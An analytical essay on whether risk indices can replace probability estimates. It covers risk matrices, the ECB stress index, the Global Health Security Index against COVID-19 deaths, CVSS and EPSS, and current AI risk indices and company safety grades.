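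The problem can remain even if exact measurements replace the categories. Frequency and severity always add up to 0.75 here, so their arithmetic mean would give every hazard the same score, 0.375. Their geometric mean would rank the hazards correctly, because risk here is the product of frequency and severity. The choice of aggregation rule matters most when hazards that score high on one component tend to score low on the other. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this to be common, because risk management has made many of the most serious hazards rare.

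Cox also worked out rules for designing a better matrix. The Eight to Late post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the most basic one, that every hazard in the top category should have a higher risk than every hazard in the bottom category. The example matrix passes this test but still gets the medium hazards wrong. Glen Alleman, a reader of the blog, objected that frequency and severity are uncertain and should not be multiplied as single numbers. The blogger agreed, but replied that Cox's results apply to the many organisations that do define risk this way.

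Vatanpour and colleagues tested for the problem using 12 infections that a blood transfusion can transmit. They took the frequencies from Canadian data for 1987 to 1996 and judged the severity of each infection themselves. The correlation between frequency and severity was strongly negative, at −0.81, as Cox's argument requires. But the matrix still ranked the infections correctly. The two rated medium had risks of 40 and 90, while the highest risk among those rated low was 3.

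A reversal appeared only after four invented hazards, based on a curve fitted to the data, were added. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real infection with a higher risk was rated low. This is mildly reassuring about risk matrices, but 12 hazards with severities rounded to powers of ten are a weak test. The low category also contained risks that differed by a factor of about 1,000, so the matrix gave no help in choosing among them.

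Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to start discussions, but should not let the ratings determine the decision. They cite a similar view from Ball and Watt, who accept that matrices can misrank hazards but think the greater danger is that people treat the colours as instructions, when sensible spending depends on much more than frequency and severity. Julian Talbot (2018) warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. That is surely true, but it does not address Cox's objection, because the ratings in Cox's example are wrong even though the user knows every frequency and severity exactly.

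Users cannot correct for the correlation using ordinal ratings alone, because the ratings do not show how much a difference of one category matters. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) also argues that users cannot make this correction, but its reason is that categories such as "low" and "high" are too coarse to show how one factor changes with another. This goes slightly too far. The correlation of −0.81 is a rank correlation, which needs only the order of the values, so ordinal ratings can reveal at least a strong negative relationship.

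In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) more radically proposes replacing such ratings with expert judgement and simple numerical models that include only the most essential factors. If there is no time for both, he would rely on either a simple model or judgement alone, because judgement is at least openly subjective. He shares the worry about hidden subjectivity with supporters of replacement, but responds by returning to experts rather than adopting scoring systems.

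### Cox on choosing a set of measures

Governments usually want to know which safeguards to pay for, as well as which hazards are worst. Many organisations score each safeguard, rank them, and work down the list until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that this procedure does not reduce risk the most when the safeguards have uncertain and correlated effects. He says scoring systems in counterterrorism, environmental protection and computer security generally ignore these correlations.

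Suppose a regulator can pay for two of three measures, and any measure that works will stop a leak. Measures A and B each work 60% of the time, and C works 50% of the time. A and B rely on the same sensor, so they always work or fail together, while C is independent of both.

| Measures | Chance of stopping a leak |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A and C | 80% |

The regulator should buy A and C, but a ranking by individual performance puts A and B first. Changing the scores does not help, because A and B are identical on their own and any system that scores measures separately gives them the same score. If that score is higher than C's, the regulator buys A and B. If it is lower, a regulator who can afford only one measure buys C, which is the worst choice. Separate scoring fails because the value of B depends on what else the regulator has bought.

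Cox recommends choosing the whole set of measures at once, with the methods investors use to choose a portfolio. Keisler and Linkov defend ranking in simpler cases. A regulator can rank measures by benefit per unit of cost if each measure reduces one risk, the losses add up, and the measures interact only through a shared budget. When measures interact in other ways, the best combination can be hard to find because there are so many possibilities.

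For catastrophes, the lack of data is probably a bigger obstacle than the calculation. With 20 measures there are 190 pairs, and nobody has seen enough catastrophic leaks to estimate their correlations, so experts would have to judge which measures are likely to fail together. Cox's result is a strong objection to buying safeguards from the top of a ranked list, but his alternative still requires judgement.

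### An index that treats correlation as a danger sign

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS), an index designed on the opposite principle from premise 3. Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca (2012) created it to measure current strain in the financial system. It combines 15 measures into five subindices for money markets, bond markets, equity markets, foreign exchange markets and financial intermediaries such as banks.

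The index rises when the subindices are correlated, because trouble in several markets at once is more dangerous to the economy than trouble in one. Its formula comes from portfolio theory, in which an investment is riskier if its parts tend to lose value together:

CISS = Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × (wᵢ × sᵢ) × (wⱼ × sⱼ)

Each *s* is the stress in one part of the system, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each *w* is its weight. ρᵢⱼ is the recent correlation between subindices *i* and *j*, which equals 1 when *i* and *j* are the same. The formula sums over every pair. In the table, all five subindices have equal weights and equal stress.

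| Stress in each subindex | Correlation between subindices | Arithmetic mean | CISS formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The arithmetic mean is the same in the first two cases, but the CISS formula gives the second a score more than four times as high. When all the markets are calm, the score stays very low even if they are correlated.

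The ECB also publishes a version for the United States and one for government debt, and *CISS of death* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2025) presents a more general framework for measuring widespread financial distress. The approach suits finance because markets produce new prices every day, enough to keep the correlations up to date. Laboratories report accidents far less often, and a common cause that has not yet occurred does not appear in their records.

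Even with good data, the formula would be poor at detecting a rare common cause like the power cut, because the failures of any two safeguards had a correlation of only 0.09. If five subindices at a stress of 0.8 had correlations that low, the CISS formula would give 0.17 instead of the 0.13 it gives with no correlation. That is a small rise for a thousandfold increase in the chance that everything fails together. An engineer could find the problem before anything failed by checking which safeguards use the same power supply.

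## Whether indices have predicted the harms they were built for

Premise 4 of the argument for replacement is that a decision-maker can learn from an index what they learned from the scenario estimate, including how likely the harm is. The best test is to look at indices of harms that later happened. Researchers have done this for an index of countries' readiness for epidemics and for a score that rates software flaws.

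### From a score to a probability

To read a probability from an index, someone has to find out how often harm followed each score. Suppose that 200 technologies had scored about 0.5 on the index in the invented case, and that seven of them had caused a catastrophe within ten years. A score of 0.5 would then correspond to a probability of 3.5%. If there are too few cases at each score, statisticians can fit a curve to all of them, such as

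p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × I))

Here *I* is the index and *p* is the probability of harm within a set period. The number *a* sets the general level of risk, and *b* sets how fast the probability rises with the score. Statisticians choose *a* and *b* to match past events, then check the curve against events they did not use to fit it.

This procedure fails when the record contains no catastrophes. The best-fitting curve then has a probability of zero at every score, and the data give no information about *b*.

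A clean record is not strong evidence of low risk either. If a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰. At 95% confidence, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

or 26% a year. This is not an estimate of the risk, only the highest value that is still compatible with the record. Longer records lower the limit slowly.

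| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual probability not rejected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 840 | 0.36% |

The last row roughly matches the experts' estimate in the invented case, since 0.36% a year is about 3.5% over ten years. A government would need more than eight centuries of safe operation to rule out a higher risk from the record alone.

Even if many sites have operated without a catastrophe, their combined risk can still be high. If 100 laboratories each operate for ten years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on each laboratory's risk falls to 0.3% a year, assuming that they fail independently. At that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the 100 is still 26% a year. This record also can't show whether an index ranks the laboratories correctly, because neither the 50 with the best scores nor the 50 with the worst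 have had a catastrophe.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is an unusually good test case because it came out in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced it together. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security Index* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021) reports that the scores came from 140 questions that researchers answered from public information. The questions fell into six categories, including detection, health systems and "risk environment", which covers social and political conditions.

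*Health system resilience and pandemic response* reports that the United States ranked first with a score of 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Singapore ranked 24th with 58.7 and China 51st with 48.2.

Data from before the pandemic gave the index some support. In *The Global Health Security Index: Useful for guiding pandemic preparedness*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe a check in which the share of a country's deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for every ten additional points on the index. But most of those deaths were from familiar diseases, so the check could not show how countries would cope with a new one.

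Early in the pandemic, countries with better scores on the Global Health Security Index tended to report more COVID-19 deaths per million people, the opposite of what the index's supporters would have expected. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, found a correlation of 0.31 between the index and reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The two assessments had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but this agreement, the kind of evidence used in factor analysis, did not show that either predicted fewer deaths.

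The timing of the comparison also affected the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look*, studied the United Kingdom and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between their scores and their reported death rates was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The countries and scores were the same throughout, but the index would have seemed misleading at first, useless at the end of 2020 and fairly good by July 2021.

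### Adjusting for age and missing deaths

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor measure of how well a country coped. A country with few tests and weak records will miss many deaths. Rich countries, which tend to score well on the index, also have older populations, and COVID-19 was much more dangerous to older people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. Instead of reported deaths they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They took estimates for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. They then calculated a comparative mortality ratio for each country:

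ratio = excess deaths / Σᵢ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here *pᵢ* is the number of people in age group *i* and *uᵢ* is the COVID-19 death rate for that age group in the United States. The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many deaths as expected for its age structure.

Before adjusting for age, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was 0.11, which was not statistically significant. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with better scores tended to have lower excess mortality ratios. With national income held constant, each additional five points on the index was associated with a 0.21 lower ratio. These figures come from the July 2023 version, to which the journal added a *Correction* (2023) in November.

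A correlation of −0.39 means the index accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The United States had the best score, but 62 countries had lower mortality ratios, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the country's weak point was the risk environment, where it ranked 30th among the 57 high-income countries in the study. They point to differing state policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

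Some parts of the index did better than the whole. The table shows how several of them correlated with the mortality ratio.

| Component | Correlation with mortality ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 |
| Overall index | −0.39 |
| Health system (whole category) | −0.29 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |
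| Trade and travel restrictions | 0.04 |

Government effectiveness alone would have predicted the ratios better than the whole index. This is clear only in hindsight, and the measure may partly reflect wealth, although it remained significant when income was held constant. Still, the result suggests that the builders' weights, which nobody in 2019 could have fitted to a pandemic, were far from the best ones for this pandemic.

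### Islands

Boyd and colleagues returned to the question in a 2025 study in *BMJ Open*. They used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced. Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition for their main analysis, though the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. Boyd's team also separated 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions, because islands could close their borders more easily.

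Outside the islands, higher scores were associated with lower mortality after adjustment for age, national income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher predicted 26.7 fewer deaths. The model explained 48% of the variation, but it also included income and corruption, so the index does not account for all of that.

Among the islands, Boyd and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between score and mortality. The islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. They conclude that the index should put more emphasis on border control. The 2019 index gave countries a better score if they had not restricted travel in response to disease. That may have been reasonable for outbreaks that border closures do little to stop, but it was a poor guide to a pandemic in which some of the most successful countries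 kept the virus out.

The separation has a good rationale, but it also affects which countries count against the index. For instance, Boyd and colleagues classify the United Kingdom, which ranked second in 2019, as an island, so it is not in the group where the index worked. Their finding would be more convincing if they had predicted it before the pandemic.

### Choosing the outcome afterwards

The result of Ledesma and colleagues also depends on whose estimates of excess deaths they use. They repeated their analysis with two other sets of estimates:

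| Source of excess deaths | Change in mortality ratio for five more points |
|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 |
| WHO | 0.07 |
| The Economist | 0.01 |

Neither of the last two figures is clearly different from zero. The three groups disagree mainly about countries that do not record most deaths, where all of them rely on statistical models. In countries that score below 40 on the index, the IHME estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. If the IHME is right, poorly prepared countries suffered badly, as the index predicted, but this relationship disappears if the WHO is right.

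Ledesma and colleagues argue that the WHO and The Economist may rely too heavily on reported deaths. They cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as were reported. On the other side, *Lancet finally publishes letters shooting down erroneous excess mortality estimates* (2023) reports criticism of the IHME's figures for expected deaths in a normal year. One objection is that those figures break with past trends, while The Economist's do not. Nobody can settle the matter without better death records from the countries concerned.

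Three of the favourable study's eight authors worked at NTI, which helped to create the index. A fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had worked on the index team's earlier study, by Rose and colleagues, which used The Economist's estimates. These ties don't make the later result wrong. The study's data are public, and its abstract reports the unfavourable results. But people with a stake in an index are more likely to look for problems with the outcome measure when the first results are bad than when they are good.

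Adjusting for age and missing deaths is clearly an improvement, and a careful researcher would have done it whatever the result. But many other choices were also defensible, including the date, the source of the estimates, the edition of the index and the treatment of islands. If an index is worthless and researchers test it against five unrelated outcome measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant relationship by luck, the chance that at least one does is 23%. This figure is only illustrative because the real choices overlap, but a relationship that appears under some choices and not others is weaker evidence than its *p* value implies.

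Choosing the components afterwards causes a similar problem. Rose and colleagues began with all the index's indicators and repeatedly removed the two with the weakest statistical support, until about two thirds of the remaining 12 were significant. Some still had the wrong sign. For example, 500 days into a country's epidemic, a one-point *better* score for political and security risk went with about two more excess deaths per 100,000 people. In the later study, better scores on the same indicator went with lower mortality. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Rose and colleagues held corruption, social cohesion and other conditions constant, but they show that one pandemic can reveal little about the right weights. Rose and colleagues say researchers would have to repeat the selection for other health emergencies.

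The dispute has continued. Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024) published a letter, *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income*, and Ledesma and colleagues (2024) replied. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that economic inequality has predicted countries' success and preparedness measures have not. In the 2023 study, however, the index's inequality indicator correlated with the mortality ratio at only −0.17, more weakly than the index as a whole.

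The builders could have avoided most of these arguments by publishing a forecast in 2019 that the index would either pass or fail. They would have had to name the outcome, the date, the adjustments and how large a difference they expected for every ten points on the index.

### The defence that an index is an inventory

Rose and colleagues reply that critics misunderstand what the index is for, and they compare it to a fire safety survey. Such a survey might record whether a building has working alarms and evacuation drills. It cannot show whether people will leave when the alarm sounds, but the alarms are still worth having. Similarly, the index lists what a country could use in an emergency, but no index can predict whether the country's leaders will use what is available. Ledesma and colleagues agree that the index was never meant as a predictive model, although their title includes the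 word "predictor".

This is a fair defence of the index and a serious problem for premise 4. A list of missing alarms can help a government decide what to buy, but it is no substitute for estimating how likely a fire is or how many people it would kill. Even the most favourable results concern what happens once a pandemic has started. A minister who read the index in October 2019 would have learned nothing about the chance of a pandemic in the next five years.

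### Software flaws, where the events are plentiful

Computer security offers a better chance to turn scores into probabilities. Researchers publish tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might use) a year, and most organisations cannot fix them all. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to decide what to fix first. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security specialists, maintains CVSS.

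Version 3.1 of CVSS calculates the score from a formula. In the simplest case, where the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the analyst computes

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

and adds the two, up to a maximum of 10. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four terms describe how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do something. A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily use to take over a system gets 0.56 for each of the three losses and 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85 for the other terms. Its impact is about 5.9 and its exploitability about 3.9, which gives a score of 9.8 after rounding up.

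Specialists chose the numbers in the earlier formula for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) by judgement. In version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, they replaced the formula with a table based on experts' comparisons of different kinds of flaw. FIRST warns in its guidance that CVSS measures severity, not risk.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, is instead built from data on attacks. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2021) fitted the first version to about 25,000 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had used 3.7%. That version used the kind of curve shown earlier, with 16 characteristics of a flaw in place of a single index, to estimate the probability of an attack within a year of the flaw's publication. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes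 version 3, which uses 1,477 characteristics and a more flexible statistical method to estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST released version 4 in March 2025.

Specialists compare such systems by coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that an organisation would have fixed by following a rule, and efficiency is the share of the vulnerabilities it fixed that attackers exploited. FIRST took the scores of 139,473 vulnerabilities on 1 October 2023 and found that attackers exploited 3,852 of them over the next 30 days.

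| Rule | Flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

An organisation that followed the CVSS rule would have fixed more of the exploited flaws, but it would have had to fix 21 times as many flaws in total. There are also enough events to estimate the probability of attack from a CVSS score. Attackers used about 4% of the flaws that scored 7 or more and about 1.2% of the rest. High-scoring flaws were therefore more than three times as likely to be attacked, but an attack is far from certain even at a score of 9.8 out of 10.

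The comparison is somewhat unfair to CVSS, since its designers did not intend it to predict attacks. EPSS also has limits. It learns only from attacks that its data suppliers detect, so it may miss a secret attack on a single target. It covers only published vulnerabilities, so it leaves out flaws that attackers find and keep secret. It estimates the likelihood of an attack but not the harm, so a hospital and a games forum would see the same probability for the same flaw. Each would still need to judge the potential damage before using that probability to guide spending.

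EPSS does not support replacing scenarios with an index, either, because it estimates the probability of a defined event in a defined period. Its developers used the record of attacks to weight its measured indicators, which include the individual CVSS ratings.

### The number of events

The two cases differ mainly in the amount of evidence. For version 3 of EPSS, Jacobs and colleagues had records of attacks on 12,243 vulnerabilities. EPSS users can compare each day's probabilities with what attackers do over the following month, and its developers can refit the model when attackers change their methods. As with the GHS Index, the people who run the system also publish the comparisons, but any error would soon show up in the data.

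The GHS Index has been tested against only one pandemic. The 195 countries it scores all faced the same virus in the same years, so their results are not independent tests. If COVID-19 had mainly killed children, or had spread through water, different capacities might have mattered and the ranking might have looked better or worse. Another pandemic might show how well the ranking holds for a different disease, but data from more countries in this one would not.

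Index builders have even less data on a new technology that has caused no catastrophe. If they fitted an index to its minor accidents, as EPSS's developers fitted theirs to everyday attacks, it might predict only minor accidents. Forecasters have no record of predicting catastrophes either, but they do state a probability. Index builders cannot be right or wrong about the chance of catastrophe until they say what probability a score such as 0.5 stands for.

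## Indices of AI risk now in use

Several organisations publish indices of AI risk, or of how well people manage it. Some score AI models, others grade the companies that build them, and one rates the state of the world.

None of these indices can yet be checked the way EPSS can be checked against attacks on software. The International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than 100 experts, found that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's warning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". (A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI systems.) Readers therefore have to judge what each index measures mainly from how it was built.

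### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers in four risk domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model receives a capability score and a safety score based on benchmarks. In biology, for example, one benchmark tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and another measures how often it refuses harmful requests. The Risk Index combines the two scores, so a model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards gets a high value.

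The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, gives the change over a year in the "cumulative maximum", the highest index that any model had reached so far. It rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. A cumulative maximum can never fall, so it would miss improvements like those in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families of models, whose indices peaked early and then declined in three of the four domains. It is a reasonable way to follow the worst case, since one dangerous model may be enough for a catastrophe, but it is not a guide to the typical new model.

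The percentages measure changes in the index, not in the probability of harm, and their size depends on the formula that combines the two scores. Concordia's summary of the report does not include that formula. Suppose a model's capability score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while its safety score stays at 0.7. The index rises by 33% (from 0.18 to 0.24) if it is capability × (1 − safety), but by 22% (from 0.45 to 0.55) if it is the average of capability and (1 − safety).

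Combining the scores also allows good safeguards to compensate for dangerous capabilities. Under the multiplying formula, these two imaginary models would tie:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Index | Index if someone removes the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, well protected | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Weak, poorly protected | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The tie is fair as long as the safeguards hold. If they fail, the strong model scores nine times as high on the index as the weak one. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, because anyone with those files can retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The 2025 report found open-weight and proprietary models broadly similar in both capability and safety, but two models with the same scores can still pose different risks if only one is open-weight.

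The report rated OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models as consistently low risk in all four domains, even though GPT-5 came close to human experts on one biology benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed them on another. Safeguards probably explain much of their low ratings, since these were the only two families whose models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

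Concordia built the platform to run the same tests repeatedly on all developers' models, because developers' own tests follow no common standard and most outside tests are done only once. The separate scores are often more useful than the index. For instance, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety, a finding that a regulator can do more with than a 38% rise in the index.

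Concordia has since published updates and announced them in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched version 2.0 of the platform, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. New versions of an index often bring new tests or scales, so the August figures can be compared with those of 2025 only if Concordia has recalculated the old values by the new method.

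### Scores from the Center for AI Safety and RAND

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, also ranks models on a public dashboard. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the "current safest frontier model" because the model had the lowest score on the dashboard's risk index. The model with the lowest score is the safest only if the index covers the dangers that matter and weights them sensibly.

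RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced the Global Risk Index, which rates AI tools for biology by their potential for misuse. These tools include programs that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 tools assessed were "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 were "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case.

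These colours are enough to decide which 28 tools to examine first, but they do not show the chance of an engineered pandemic, which also depends on who has the tools and what else they can do. RAND now plans to keep the index up to date with automated searches for new tools and to build a calculator that lets developers rate their own. It says the calculator's result will not be a safety certificate.

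### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence for each indicator, and seven outside experts then grade each company from A to F in every domain. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute averages the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

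The table shows the results of the Summer 2026 edition, including the grades for the "existential safety" domain. This domain covers companies' strategies for keeping very advanced AI under control and their research on the problem.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | yes |
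| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | no |

The overall scores are close to a simple average of the six domain grades, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information, for example, partly offsets its D+ in existential safety. A reader who cares mainly about catastrophes might give existential safety half the weight, which would lower Anthropic's score to about 2.05, a C, but leave the order of the top three companies unchanged.

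The index measures practices, which are only one of the things that determine risk. A careful company can still build the most dangerous system. Anthropic has the highest grade, but its Mythos system, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, is also the main example of an alarming new capability in the institute's own report. Nor is Mistral's lowest grade evidence that its models are the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

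Missing evidence is another difficulty. The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but the experts may also have given the other companies low grades partly because they had less evidence about them. The survey covered matters that outsiders can rarely observe, such as protection for whistleblowers. Taking part is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its standing slightly just by completing the survey.

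Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reports and companies' own disclosures. This is awkward because the institute concludes that companies' stated commitments don't reliably indicate what they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had the same problem when it scored the safety policies of twelve developers. Many commitments were so vague that nobody could tell what a company would do or whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median.

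The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for them to be frank about powerful companies, but outsiders cannot see how much the seven disagreed or test how much the ranking depends on any one of them. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek could run such a test on INFORM because its weights are public.

The index has clear strengths as a way of putting pressure on companies. It names them and gives each one a list of things to do, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or setting measurable thresholds for danger. It also keeps most of its indicators from one edition to the next. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F, though two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, may account for part of these changes. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned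 for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. This does not by itself make the grades wrong, since the experts come from outside the institute and it publishes the evidence they used.

### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a Swiss business school, launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight stands for the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning highly capable AI that acts without human oversight, could be dangerous for humanity. In March 2026, IMD moved the clock from 20 to 18 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2026), where it remained in early September.

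IMD's AI Safety Clock depends on how sophisticated AI is, how independently it can act, and how much it can do in the physical world. Regulation can slow the clock or turn it back. The project's page, *AI Safety Clock*, describes desk research, expert opinion, and a dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, but it gives no formula for converting these into minutes on the clock.

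The March announcement mentions new language models, chip deals worth billions, humanoid robots, job cuts at Amazon, autonomous weapons, and the start of enforcement of the European Union's AI law. A reader cannot tell how much each contributed, or whether the European law held the clock back at all. The announcement gives no calculation that someone who expected three minutes instead of two could check.

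The clock's precise reading also makes it easy to do arithmetic that the method cannot support. For example, the clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that rate would reach midnight in late summer 2028. The reading is at best ordinal, because nobody has defined how much danger a minute represents.

IMD describes its clock as more rigorous than the probabilities that well-known figures have given for an AI catastrophe, which it regards as speculative and subjective. This comes close to arguing that the clock should replace those probabilities. However, IMD's experts also have to decide where to put the hand, so the clock replaces one kind of judgement with another. IMD calls the clock's position a "symbolic representation" and does not claim to predict anything.

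The clock's stated purpose is to inform the public, officials and business leaders, and it probably does that better than a table of benchmark scores. People can see at once that the hand has moved closer to midnight and then read why. The difference between 18 and 21 minutes hardly matters for that purpose, as long as nobody uses the number to set a budget.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* describes a public dashboard that shows the probabilities a group of AI models assign each week to catastrophic events, including AI-related catastrophes, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Each model searches for sources and gives a short reason for its figure. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

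The models' forecasts refer to defined events, unlike the clock's minutes, but they are still judgements. The institute reports that the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. As with human forecasters, success on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on catastrophes. The models may also share errors, because developers train them on much of the same text.

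### A checklist of 64 factors

Murphy and Matthews presented their 64 factors in 2026 at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They wanted to counter familiar biases in how organisations rate the risks of the AI they use. For example, teams under pressure to launch a product tend to be too optimistic, and people give too much weight to the incident they remember best.

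They derived the factors by reasoning. Using existing lists of risks and practices from banking and general risk management, they sorted AI risks into seven categories, including data, security and outside suppliers. For each category, they asked which observable conditions make a failure more likely and which make it more harmful. They describe no statistical method for selecting factors, and they did not compare organisations that had failures with organisations that had none. If the risk is a formative construct, choosing factors by their causal role is the right way to begin, but it provides no evidence for the weights.

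As a rule of thumb, Murphy and Matthews suggest starting each rating at 1 and adding a point for every factor that applies, on a scale that ends at 5. If a system has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable, three factors apply and the impact of a data leak is rated 4. The ratings then go into a formula:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

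A likelihood of 3, an impact of 4 and a control rating of 2 give a score of 7.2. Even controls with the worst possible rating, 1, still reduce the score by a fifth, and controls rated 5 reduce it to zero however dangerous the system is. Factors beyond the fourth make no difference, because the rating has already reached 5.

Murphy and Matthews accept that some factors overlap, but expect small overlaps to have little effect on an additive score. On a five-point scale, however, counting one factor twice could raise an impact rating from 3 to 4, which increases the risk score by a third. They would probably answer that the rule is only a guideline and that experts should adjust the ratings to the case. That would help, but it would also bring back some of the judgement that the factors were meant to reduce.

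Nobody has yet shown that the checklist works. Murphy and Matthews say that organisations still need to test whether it leads to better decisions or fewer incidents, and that some factors may add more risk together than they do separately. To show why better assessment is needed, they cite several failures, including a trading program that cost Knight Capital $440 million. Researchers could use cases like these in a first test, scoring past projects using only documents written before the outcome was known and checking whether those that failed had more of the factors.

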